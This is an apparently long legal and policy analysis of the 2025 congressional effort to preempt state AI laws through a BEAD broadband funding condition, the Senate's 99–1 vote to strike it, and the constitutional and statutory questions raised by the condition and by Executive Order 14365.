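| House-passed bill, May 22 | 10 years | Ban on enforcement | None | The same, plus provisions with criminal penalties |
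| Cruz's text, June 5, revised late June | 10 years | Funding condition | $500 million | "Tech-neutral" general laws, according to his committee |
| Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | Funding condition | $500 million | General laws, including on child safety and likeness, that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
| Enacted law, July 4 | None | None | None | No state law affected |

Critics focused on the exemption for general laws, which protected a law only if it could deal with AI without an "undue or disproportionate burden". In a statement that Cantwell's staff published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a coalition of more than 130 organizations argued that many recent state laws "burden AI systems by design" because legislatures wrote them in response to new AI products. Americans for Responsible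 Innovation, an advocacy group, thought even the ELVIS Act might not survive.

The coalition overstated one point when it said that states would have to prove their laws imposed no such burden, because the text did not say who had to prove it. A supporter could also argue that "undue" excludes the ordinary cost of obeying a law, and that Congress would not have listed child-safety laws as examples if it expected most of them to fail. "Disproportionate" is harder to defend. A rule requiring companion chatbots to respond safely to suicidal teenagers falls almost entirely on AI companies, and a developer's lawyer would call that disproportionate. The critics were probably right that the laws Blackburn most wanted to save would have ended up in court.

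Blackburn came to agree that the text did too little. On Monday night, about a day after announcing the deal, she said its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025). She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as an online privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on how online platforms treat minors.

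### The vote

Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to remove the provision. Blackburn then offered her own with Cantwell. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, cosponsored it, and the Congressional Record lists Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim as cosponsors added later. The amendment's full text was "Strike section 40012," which removed both the pause and the $500 million.

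The Senate reached the provision after 4 a.m. on July 1, during the vote-a-rama. Cruz called up the five-year compromise and then abandoned it. According to the Congressional Record (2025), he said that a few hours earlier the deal "was set to pass" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He blamed its collapse on China, California governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the Republican governors.

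Cruz then told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". He withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out yes or no and their individual votes aren't recorded. Blackburn said that Congress had repeatedly failed to legislate on new technology while the states had protected children and performers. She then asked for a recorded vote.

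The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only no vote. MeriTalk called him "the single yes vote on the AI regulation amendment", which is the reverse of what the roll call shows. Insurance Journal (2025) correctly reported that he alone voted to retain the ban. Tillis opposed Trump's wider budget bill, so loyalty to the package does not explain his vote.

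Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* described the final provision as a five-year freeze. But Cruz had withdrawn the five-year version before the vote, so the Senate removed the ten-year version.

Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's changes on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, with two Republicans opposed, and Trump signed the bill the next day. These margins gave Republican leaders a good reason not to fight for the moratorium. One more Republican "no" vote would have defeated the bill in the Senate, and two more would have defeated it in the House, where Greene had already threatened to switch her vote.

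### What 99–1 measures

The 99–1 vote is not good evidence of near-total opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws. Once Cruz withdrew the compromise and conceded, the provision was certain to be removed. A Republican who liked the idea would have gained nothing by voting to keep it and would have left a record of voting against state child-safety laws. The clearest sign that senators' votes did not reflect their views on preemption is that Cruz himself voted to remove the provision. If Blackburn had accepted his suggestion of a voice vote, there would have been no recorded tally.

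Several senators who voted to remove the moratorium favored preemption in some form. In May, ten Republican senators told the Associated Press they were sympathetic to a national AI framework. Moreno complained that month about "a patchwork of 50 states", and Mike Rounds of South Dakota said that state-by-state regulation would be "a real mess". Both voted on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Blackburn asked for preemption in her statement, provided that Congress first passed federal protections to replace the state ones. Cantwell also said after the vote that it would allow work on "a new federal framework", though she wanted that framework to protect consumers.

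A contested vote would have been much closer. The Senate's 47 Democrats and independents needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium, because a tied vote would have left it in the bill. Blackburn, Collins and Murkowski sponsored the amendment, so opponents needed one more. Cruz's decision to give up suggests that he expected them to find at least one, but it does not show how many they would have found. Steyer said that the moratorium had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier.

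The vote still has some value as evidence. Cruz was committee chairman and had the parliamentarian's approval, industry support and, by his account, Trump's praise, but he could not hold together 50 votes. The provision also failed the first time senators had to take a recorded vote on it. The full House had voted on it only as a small part of a huge bill.

Supporters of preemption did not treat the result as final. Guthrie said soon afterward, "We're still gonna work it". By November, opponents in Congress were urging party leaders not to revive the moratorium in the annual defense bill, according to a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025).

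### Did the funding condition cost votes?

Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, which gave opponents a second objection. Axios reported that Republican critics valued their own states' AI laws and disliked putting "popular internet grants at risk". Markey's office said the provision would have forced states into "an impossible choice" between protecting consumers and expanding broadband. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's staff called an earlier federal decision to delay states' broadband construction and the moratorium a "one-two punch".

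The argument suited rural states especially well. Their senators had waited years for BEAD to build networks, and a flat ban would not have threatened that money. By June states had already spent some of it on administration and worker training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). Even if Cruz was right that the revised condition spared those older grants, he had to spend the last week of June explaining a grant program's text instead of arguing for national AI rules.

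However, most of the organized opposition began before broadband was involved. The attorneys general and state legislators wrote their letters against the House ban. The Republican governors wrote three weeks after Cruz released his version, but their letter did not mention broadband. They described the provision as a ten-year prohibition on state AI protections, as they might have described the House text. Blackburn's explanations were also about children, performers and conservatives, and she left the deal over its exemptions.

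The broadband condition probably lost Cruz some support but was not the main reason for his defeat. A flat ban would have faced opposition from the same governors, and the Byrd rule would probably have removed it before the vote. The condition may have done more harm by weakening the moratorium itself. Club for Growth, a conservative group, backed the moratorium so that "states like California & Colorado" could not "regulate AI to death". But on Cruz's own reading of the text, he was asking Republican senators to defy their governors for a moratorium that those two states could refuse.

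## Would the Senate's 2025 funding condition have been constitutional?

The Senate removed the AI moratorium before any court could rule on it. Whether it was constitutional depended partly on how much money a state could lose. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake, while Cantwell said the whole $42.45 billion BEAD program was. Cruz kept changing the text during June 2025, and each of them was right about part of it.

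### Which money was at risk

A federal agency "obligates" grant money when it legally commits to pay it, and "deobligates" the money when it cancels that commitment. By June 2025 NTIA had obligated all the original BEAD money to states and territories, but they could not spend it on building networks until NTIA approved their final plans.

Cruz's June 5 text, reprinted in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding*, had three relevant clauses. The first barred NTIA from obligating any "amounts made available to carry out this section" to a state that did not comply with the moratorium. The "section" was the statute that created BEAD. The second let NTIA deobligate a noncompliant state's grants, and the third required states to certify their compliance in regular reports. Cruz's office relied on the fact that NTIA had already obligated the older money.

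The June 25 revision weakened that argument. It applied the first clause to money obligated for the spending of "any other subgrantee", meaning the companies that states pay to build networks. Cantwell's staff pointed out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that states had not yet committed any money to those companies, so the clause could freeze the entire program. They gave the example of Utah, which had $317 million in BEAD money and an AI disclosure law. On their reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law to use the money, even if it wanted none of the new grants. If it refused, NTIA could give its share to states that had accepted the pause.

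The staff overstated part of this, because the pause applied only to states that received an obligation after the bill became law. A state that received no new obligation could truthfully certify that it was complying. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) described a more plausible way for the condition to reach the older money. If NTIA canceled a state's grant for poor performance and then offered the money again, the new obligation would come after the bill became law, so the pause would apply. This was a realistic worry, because NTIA had just rewritten BEAD's rules and was prompting states to request changes to their award agreements, according to The Daily Signal.

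Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, also said that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". The Center for American Progress observed in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that this could hardly happen unless every state accepted the pause. Cantwell's reading of the June 25 text was therefore better, though some of her staff's reasons were weak.

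The June 27 revision settled most of the dispute by limiting each clause to states that had received some of the new $500 million. In *The AI moratorium*, a follow-up commentary, Bullock (2025) concluded that a state could now clearly opt out by declining the new money. If NTIA canceled and re-offered the older money, the pause would no longer come with it.

A state that accepted the new money could still lose all its BEAD funding if it broke the pause. The text let NTIA deobligate "grant funds awarded to" such a state. Bullock noted that the same words introduce the penalties for waste and fraud, which plainly cover a state's entire grant. The drafters also used the $500 million to define which states faced the penalty, but not to limit what those states could lose. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise kept this wording. Cantwell was therefore right about states that took the new money, though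 Cruz was right about those that refused it.

Cantwell also claimed that Lutnick could reject the broadband plan of a state that declined the new money. Nothing in the text supported this, and a state could have sued if he had rejected its plan. But the description of the new money as optional came from Cruz's press releases, not the text.

### How much a state stood to lose

The table compares a state's average share of the new money and of the original money with the budget of a hypothetical state that spends $50 billion a year. For the two Supreme Court cases, it applies the percentages from the Medicaid ruling to the same budget.

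| What a state could lose | Amount | Share of a $50 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the new $500 million | $8.9 million | 0.02% |
| Average share of the original $42.45 billion | $758 million | 1.5% |
| Highway money in *Dole* (upheld) | Under $250 million | Under 0.5% |
| Medicaid money in *NFIB* (struck down) | Over $5 billion | Over 10% |

On Cruz's reading, the coercion argument fails easily because the new money is a tiny fraction of what South Dakota risked in *Dole*. On Cantwell's reading, the loss is about three times the *Dole* ceiling but less than a sixth of the Medicaid figure. BEAD is also a one-time grant, so a state that spent its $758 million over four years would lose about 0.4 percent of its budget each year, which is below the *Dole* ceiling.

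Texas had the largest share, $3.3 billion, according to Government Technology. That is well under 10 percent of the state's budget, because Texas spends several times $33 billion a year. Small rural states had more to lose relative to their budgets. An average share, about $760 million, equals 10 percent of a $7.6 billion budget, and a few of the least populous states spend about that much in a year. Even for those states, the share is a single grant, while the Medicaid payments that the Court considered in 2012 were annual.

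How a state could lose money matters as well as how much. Unlike the Medicaid expansion, the final AI text let a state that refused the new money keep its old funding, so nothing forced it to accept. The pressure would have come after acceptance, because a state that took an average share of the new money, $8.9 million, would have risked losing 85 times that amount in older funding if it broke the pause.

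### Relatedness and changed terms

The bill could satisfy two of the *Dole* limits on either reading. Congress could easily say that it was spending for the general welfare, and a state does not violate the Constitution by not regulating AI companies.

Whether the condition was related to the funding is a harder question. Cruz's text expanded BEAD so that states could also spend its money on infrastructure for AI systems. Congress could reasonably claim an interest in AI rules if it was helping to pay for AI infrastructure. The connection is loose, because a law on companion chatbots does not change the cost of a data center, and states could also have spent the new money on ordinary broadband. A court would probably still have accepted it, because the Supreme Court has been lenient about relatedness.

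The connection to the original BEAD money is much weaker, because Congress provided it in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* (2025), welcomed the idea of a moratorium but described AI law and broadband as "two unrelated areas of policy". A defender could answer that people use AI over the internet, so state rules that make AI services worse also make a broadband connection less valuable. But that argument would connect broadband funding to almost any law on online business, which is the problem O'Connor saw with highways. Under her stricter test, the pause would fail on either reading because it did not govern how states spent the federal money.

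States had also joined BEAD when it had no AI condition. The clear notice rule prevents Congress from imposing what the Court in *Pennhurst* called "post acceptance or 'retroactive' conditions" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). In *Bennett*, the Court said that a state agrees to the legal requirements in place when the government makes the grant. On the broad reading of the June 25 text, states that had spent about two years planning their networks would have had to accept a new condition to use money the government had already promised them. The final text avoided this problem for states that turned down the new money, while states that took it would have agreed to the change.

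### Clear notice

News reports differed on which money the first Senate text covered. Roll Call reported that the pause was a condition of the $500 million, while Brodkin (2025) wrote in *Ted Cruz can't get all Republicans to back his fight* that states regulating AI would have been unable to get any BEAD money. If a judge had found the text ambiguous, the clear notice rule would have favored the states, and NTIA could have withheld only the new $500 million, even if Cantwell's reading was the more natural one. Bullock and Arnold, however, thought that the June 25 deobligation clause "clearly and unambiguously" covered the original BEAD money. If they were right, states would have had to rely on relatedness or coercion arguments to protect it.

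A state also needed to know which of its laws it was promising not to enforce. The Markup reported that Stanford researchers had counted 131 AI laws enacted in 43 states since 2016. Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, thought the pause would block three of his state's laws, on deepfakes of political candidates, fabricated sexual images, and forged likenesses used to harm or defraud people. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, expected technology companies to argue that the pause blocked any consumer-protection case over a product with an AI component. Cruz's staff said in a Senate Commerce Committee release that the protection for "tech-neutral" laws extended to privacy, child safety and explicit content.

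### The 2021 condition on state tax cuts

The closest precedent comes from the American Rescue Plan Act, the pandemic relief law that Democrats passed by reconciliation in March 2021. It gave the states and the District of Columbia $195.3 billion to spend on the pandemic and its economic effects, extra pay for essential workers, services that had lost tax revenue, and water, sewer or broadband projects.

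The act also barred states from using the aid to "directly or indirectly offset" a loss of revenue caused by a tax cut. A state that did so had to repay that amount. Like the AI pause, this condition restricted the policies a state could adopt under its own powers, and Congress could not have imposed it as a direct order.

The difficulty was that money is interchangeable. If a state spends $2 billion in aid on services it would otherwise have paid for itself, then cuts taxes by the same amount, the aid has arguably paid for the tax cut, even if the state never planned it that way. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told senators that this raised "thorny questions". In May 2021 her department issued a rule comparing each state's revenue with what it collected in fiscal 2019, adjusted for inflation. A state could cut taxes if it covered the cost through economic growth, other tax increases or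 certain spending cuts.

Nearly two dozen states challenged the condition, according to *Spending Clause Standing*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. Federal trial judges in Kentucky and Texas found it coercive. The aid equaled 31 percent of Mississippi's 2021 budget, 13 percent of Texas's and 7 percent of Louisiana's, far more than an average BEAD share. Three federal appeals courts then ruled for the states because the condition was unclear, without deciding whether it was coercive.

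The Sixth Circuit ruled first, in a November 2022 opinion reproduced in the U.S. Solicitor General's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2023). The court found that the act did not explain how to calculate a reduction in revenue, how to tell whether a tax cut had caused it, or what counted as an indirect offset. It dismissed Kentucky's claim because Treasury had given up the broadest reading of the act in its rule and Kentucky had shown no other injury. Tennessee's claim could continue because the state was spending money to comply.

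The Sixth Circuit treated clear notice as a rule for interpreting spending statutes. It held that Treasury could not enforce the condition against Tennessee, but did not call the condition unconstitutional. Four judges dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case, writing that no earlier spending case had blocked an entire provision in advance because it was vague, and that Tennessee had understood the offer well enough to accept it.

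The Eleventh Circuit's *West Virginia v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2023) went further. Ruling for 13 states, the court held that the Constitution requires clear notice and that a condition can be invalid without it. Judge Andrew Brasher gave the example of a state that cuts its sales tax and then collects more money than the year before because people buy more. The state may still have collected less than it would have at the old rate, and the act did not specify which comparison to use.

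The federal government argued that Treasury's rule had fixed this by choosing 2019. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed because the power to set funding conditions belongs to Congress. The court said an agency can fill gaps in a condition, but the condition must be understandable from the statute itself. It was also troubled that Congress had applied such an unusual restriction to every tax a state imposed.

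In *Texas v. Yellen* (2024), the Fifth Circuit adopted the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning. The trial judge had struck down the condition because it banned tax cuts, but Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that it was unconstitutional because it "might" ban them. She contrasted it with *Dole*, where every state knew exactly what it was agreeing to. She also imagined a health grant that states could not use "to advance injustice", where a state would know that a condition existed but not what it required. The Justice Department had already told Congress that it would not appeal the Eleventh Circuit's decision, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

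These rulings blocked only the condition, so the states kept their aid. If a court had done the same with the AI pause, participating states would have kept both the broadband money and their AI laws.

The AI pause was clearer than the tax condition. Its text defined AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and it plainly covered laws like Colorado's AI Act. In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit upheld a similarly general condition, which required Georgia's prisons to use the "least restrictive means" when they limited religious practice. The court considered this clear enough because judges already knew the standard, even though Georgia could not predict every application. A defender of the pause could make the same argument about its exemption for general laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

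The outer limits of the condition were unclear, especially because it defined automated decision systems broadly. Cantwell's staff thought the definition might cover insurance algorithms and the models that regulators use to set utility rates. NTIA could have published a list of covered laws, but under the Fifth and Eleventh Circuit rulings, a list could not fix a condition that was too unclear in the statute. A court would probably have upheld the pause in general but refused to let NTIA punish a state over a law that the condition did not clearly cover.

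### Valid or not?

The main defense of the final text is that states could refuse the money. Congress was offering new funds, so a state that declined would have lost nothing it already had. The average offer was worth 0.02 percent of a $50 billion state budget. The new program paid for AI infrastructure, which gave it some connection to AI law, and a state attorney general could have identified the main laws at stake before the state accepted. Defenders could also argue that states often risk losing a whole grant by breaking its terms. On these facts, a court would probably have upheld the condition on the $500 million. The June 25 text was much harder to defend, because NTIA could have used it to withhold money from states that did not want to join the new program.

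The case against the final text is strongest for a state that accepted. Suppose a small rural state takes $9 million in 2026. Two years later its attorney general sues a company whose chatbot harmed a child, believing that the exemption for child-safety laws covers the case. If NTIA disagrees, it could cancel hundreds of millions of dollars in broadband funding that the state had expected since 2023. That resembles the threat Roberts objected to in the Medicaid case, and if a court found the condition coercive, the state's agreement would not make it valid under *Landor*. A court could have resolved the problem by letting NTIA recover only the $9 million. The pause would have remained in force, but a state could then have escaped it by repaying a very small grant.

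## Can the president add AI conditions to grants without Congress?

Five months after the Senate removed the moratorium, President Trump tried to get a similar result without a vote in Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Commerce Department to deny leftover broadband money to states whose AI laws the department considered too burdensome. Cruz's final text had offered states new money on new terms, but Trump wanted to add a condition to money that Congress had provided in 2021 under a statute that does not mention AI.

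### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set a deadline of March 11, 2026, 90 days after Trump signed it, for two actions. The commerce secretary had to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified "onerous" ones, and NTIA had to issue a notice explaining which states could receive the remaining BEAD money. The notice had to bar states with laws identified as onerous from receiving non-deployment funds, as far as federal law permitted.

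The order gave Commerce little guidance on which laws to list. A law is onerous if it conflicts with the order's policy, which is a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The order specifically criticizes only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state has since replaced.

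A draft that leaked in November 2025 had also attacked California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculative. The final order dropped those passages, which Bullock thought lowered the chance that Commerce would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He also noted that the order's exception for child-safety laws covers only the bill that White House officials were to draft for Congress. Commerce could therefore list a child-safety law as onerous. Some conservative commentators expected federal agencies to leave such laws alone in practice, but Bullock pointed out that states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child-safety laws.

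Trump also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, for which the agency chooses among applicants, and determine whether it could limit them to states without conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

### How $21 billion became available

The non-deployment funds are this large because NTIA changed BEAD's rules in June 2025. Until then, states had expected to spend most of the money on fiber-optic networks, and many had approval to spend some of it on other things, such as digital literacy classes, devices and mapping.

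NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) removed the preference for fiber and made states bid out every eligible location again. Satellite and wireless companies could compete on equal terms. A state had to choose the combination of bids that cost the program least, and could weigh speed or other qualities only among bids within 15 percent of the lowest. NTIA also withdrew its approval of the three final plans it had accepted, from Louisiana, Delaware and Nevada.

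Construction became much cheaper as a result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February 2026 that Louisiana's cost had fallen from more than $1.3 billion to less than $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Confirms No Effort to Rescind BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). At the same hearing, Senator Jerry Moran said Kansas would spend only 37 percent of its allocation.

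The notice had also withdrawn approval of every non-deployment use, so states had far more money left over and no approved way to spend it until NTIA issued new guidance. The administration calls the leftover money savings for taxpayers. But Randall pointed out in the trade magazine Broadband Communities that NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, had not explained how it could be a saving if it was not going back to the Treasury.

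### What the statute gives each state

Under the BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. 1702, NTIA must divide the $42.45 billion among the states by formula. Each state gets at least $100 million, and NTIA divides most of the rest according to each state's share of the country's locations without adequate internet service. If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA must redistribute the unused amount to other states under the same formula, so the statute does not create a national pool of leftover money.

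To get its allocation, a state submits an initial proposal and then a final one. Subsection (e) directs NTIA to determine whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest, serves the purposes of the act and complies with subsection (f). If NTIA approves the final proposal, it "shall make available" the remainder of the state's allocation.

Subsection (f) lists what the money can pay for. Besides building networks, a state can connect institutions such as schools and libraries, collect data and make maps, install internet equipment in apartment buildings, and help people get online, including by giving them devices. The last item is any other use that NTIA considers necessary to further the program's goals.

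States therefore have a strong claim to the money. NTIA finished approving the final proposals in August 2026, and under the plain words of subsection (e), that approval entitled each state to the rest of its allocation. The Supreme Court enforced similar wording in *Train v. City of New York* (1975), when it held that the Nixon administration could not allot less sewage-treatment money than Congress had directed.

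NTIA can reply that it approved only construction plans, because its 2025 notice told states to leave everything else out of their final proposals. It can then argue that no state has yet proposed a non-deployment use for it to approve. But the statute allows each state only one final proposal, which weakens this reply. The statute does let NTIA accept corrections, but the proposals lack non-deployment uses because NTIA told states to omit them.

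An AI condition could also move money from one state to another. If NTIA refused to approve any non-deployment use in California because of SB 53, California's money would count as unused once the deadline passed, and NTIA would have to distribute it among the other states. A state's AI law would then have changed an allocation that Congress based on the number of homes without good internet service.

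### Who sets the terms of a grant?

Congress holds the spending power, and money can leave the Treasury only under an appropriation. States can therefore argue that a president has no power of his own to attach conditions to a grant.

The administration's best argument is that Congress often lets agencies write the conditions. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a health department rule that stopped federally funded family-planning clinics from counseling patients about abortion. The statute itself only barred funding for programs that used abortion as a method of family planning. If Congress has given an agency discretion, the president can generally tell the agency how to use it.

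Trump's order also tells agencies to stay within the law, which makes the order itself difficult to strike down. In 2001 President George W. Bush barred agencies and grant recipients from requiring contractors on federally funded construction projects to sign agreements with unions. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that order in *Building and Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), partly because it applied only "to the extent permitted by law". The court reasoned that if a statute prevented an agency from imposing the ban, the order told the agency to follow the statute. In July 2025 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to let an order on federal layoffs take effect, without judging the layoff plans that agencies would write.

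A lawsuit against Executive Order 14365 alone could therefore fail even if no agency could lawfully carry out the order's funding provisions. A lawsuit against an NTIA notice would be more likely to succeed, because the court would have to decide what the BEAD statute allows.

### What may NTIA decide?

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it. McGrail (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues in *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that Congress never gave NTIA power over state AI policy.

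The administration would probably rely on the broad phrases in subsections (e) and (f), which Trump's order cites. NTIA must decide whether a proposal is in the "public interest" and serves the act's purposes. It could argue that AI products give people a reason to want fast internet service, so state laws that hold those products back make federally funded networks less useful. It could add that the statute lets it issue whatever guidance is "necessary or appropriate" to run the program.

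*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) also helps the administration. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the health department require staff vaccinations at hospitals and nursing homes that took Medicare and Medicaid money. The statute did not mention vaccinating staff, but the majority thought the requirement was covered by the health secretary's power to set conditions he found necessary for patients' health and safety.

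McGrail reads "public interest" more narrowly because the surrounding words require NTIA to judge the proposed use of the money. If Utah and Idaho both proposed to buy laptops for rural libraries, the two uses would be identical, even if the states regulated chatbot companies differently. NTIA could reject both purchases as wasteful, but the text would give it no basis for approving only one. The vaccination rule is different because it protected patients in the institutions that Congress was paying.

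McGrail also objects that the administration's theory has no stopping point, since NTIA could use it to deny broadband money to states that restrict cryptocurrency.

If a court finds the statute ambiguous, McGrail expects states to win under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. He acknowledges that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to regulations. But in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court used it against a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student loans and refused to exempt government benefits from it. That makes it harder to argue that grants fall outside the doctrine.

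NTIA's 2025 notice would also be awkward for the administration. It called the Biden administration's labor and climate requirements for BEAD "extralegal" and removed them because they were not in the statute, and an AI condition is not in the statute either. The administration could respond that states complied with the Biden-era terms for three years, which suggests that everyone once accepted a broad view of NTIA's powers. But compliance doesn't make a term lawful, and wage or climate rules for building a network are much closer to the subject of the grant than a state's AI laws are.

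NTIA might also rely on a general federal grant regulation that lets an agency end an award that no longer serves "agency priorities". It cited this regulation when it withdrew its approval of the three final plans, and it could try to cite AI policy as a new priority. But the regulation applies only as far as the law authorizes, so it would not authorize a condition that conflicted with the BEAD statute.

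### Did states have notice?

As with the June 25 version of the Senate text, states could object that the AI condition came long after they had joined the program.

The administration can answer that states have not accepted the non-deployment money yet. The statute has always made each payment depend on NTIA's approval, so no state could be sure of receiving its full share. If NTIA published the AI condition first, each state could read it before deciding whether to take the money.

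That answer addresses when states receive notice, but not where the notice comes from. States must be able to find a condition in the statute or in rules the statute clearly authorizes, as the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits required in the cases about state tax cuts. An AI condition would have weaker legal support than the tax condition, because Congress had at least mentioned taxes.

If Commerce could add laws to its list later, a state might accept the money and then lose it over a law that had seemed safe at the time.

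### Is AI law related to broadband?

The order requires NTIA to explain in its notice how differing state AI laws threaten the networks BEAD pays for, the growth of AI products that depend on fast connections, and the goal of universal service. The White House evidently expected a dispute over whether the AI conditions are related to the purpose of the grants.

The argument has the same weakness as it did for the Senate's moratorium, because the connection is remote for many of the laws the order seems to target. A law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans does not affect the cost of running a cable to a farm or whether the farmer will pay for the service.

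McGrail doubts that relatedness would decide the case, because a judge who agreed that AI rules affect BEAD's purposes would probably find the condition related, and one who disagreed would already have ruled for the states on the statute. He also expects a coercion claim to fail. West Virginia, one of the states with the most at stake, had roughly $570 million in non-deployment funds, about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget and far below the share threatened in the Medicaid case.

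### How courts treated immigration conditions

Courts have ruled many times on grant conditions that the executive branch added without Congress, mostly in immigration disputes. In January 2017 Trump ordered officials to make "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants. San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for them, two to one, in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018). Chief Judge Sidney Thomas wrote that the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, and that Congress had not authorized the president to withhold these grants. The government argued that the order was harmless because it applied only as far as the law allowed, but the majority held that this wording could not override the order's plain commands. The majority also found the original nationwide injunction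 too broad and limited it to California.

Like the 2017 order, Trump's AI order contains a command to make states ineligible for funding and a phrase limiting that command to what the law allows. But the AI order names one program and cites a statute that gives NTIA some discretion. The 2017 order covered federal grants in general, and the government could not identify a statute that authorized it.

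The Justice Department tried a narrower approach in 2017. It required cities and states that took money from its main policing grant, the Byrne program, to give immigration agents access to jails and notice before releasing certain prisoners. Like BEAD, the Byrne program distributes money by formula. Federal appeals courts in Chicago, Philadelphia, San Francisco and Boston ruled against the department. The Second Circuit, in New York, disagreed in 2020, ruling that the statute's provisions on applications and reporting gave the department enough authority. The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict because the parties dropped the cases in 2021, after Joe Biden became president.

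These cases are the closest precedent for a BEAD condition. Four of the five appeals courts thought that general administrative language did not let an agency add policy demands to a formula grant. But the BEAD statute requires NTIA to judge whether a proposal serves the public interest, a duty the Byrne statute did not give the attorney general. A court could uphold some BEAD conditions on that basis, though it would still have to explain how the duty extends to AI laws.

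Trump's second administration added immigration terms to many more grants in 2025, and trial judges blocked most of those that states and cities challenged:

- In April, Judge William Orrick in San Francisco, who had also ruled against the 2017 order, barred the government from withholding funds from a group of cities and counties under two new orders.
- In June, Judge Barbara Rothstein in Seattle blocked immigration terms in homelessness and transit grants.
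- In September, Judge William Smith in Rhode Island ruled for a group of states that objected to terms on disaster and security grants. The Department of Homeland Security then wrote the terms into its award letters anyway, to take effect if a higher court reversed him, and he ordered it to remove them.
- In November, Judge John McConnell, also in Rhode Island, ruled for 20 states against a similar term on transportation money. He found that Congress had not authorized it and that it had little to do with transportation.

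The government appealed both West Coast rulings to the Ninth Circuit, whose 2018 decision favors the cities. The 2025 rulings show how trial judges would probably approach an AI condition, but most of those rulings relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Congress exempted BEAD from that statute.

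### Could states get a court to rule?

The exemption is only one of the obstacles to a BEAD lawsuit. Under the BEAD statute, only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., can review NTIA's decisions, and it must uphold them unless they resulted from corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct. These grounds closely follow those for canceling a private arbitrator's award, but Congress left out an important one, which lets a judge cancel an award if the arbitrator exceeded his powers.

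States would answer that a decision outside NTIA's authority is not a decision "under this section", so the limits do not apply. McGrail notes that in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described this kind of review as narrow and refused to allow it where Congress had provided another way to challenge the agency. States could reply that review limited to corruption and misconduct gives them no real way to make their case.

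States would do better to bring constitutional claims, which judges are reluctant to bar. Even constitutional claims are harder to bring in federal court in Washington than in San Francisco. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit, in *Global Health Council v. Trump*, rejected a constitutional challenge to the withholding of foreign aid because it considered the dispute statutory. A claim that NTIA exceeded its authority under the BEAD statute could fail for the same reason. The claim that states lacked clear notice looks safer, since the notice requirement comes from the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. States thus have the better legal argument, but they might struggle to find a court with the power to accept it.

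### Discretionary grants

The order's other funding provision could eventually affect more money than the BEAD provision. Many agencies choose grant winners through competitions, and a rejected applicant usually has no right to the money. Bullock considers the two funding provisions the part of the order most likely to influence state AI laws, because some states might drop their bills rather than risk losing federal money.

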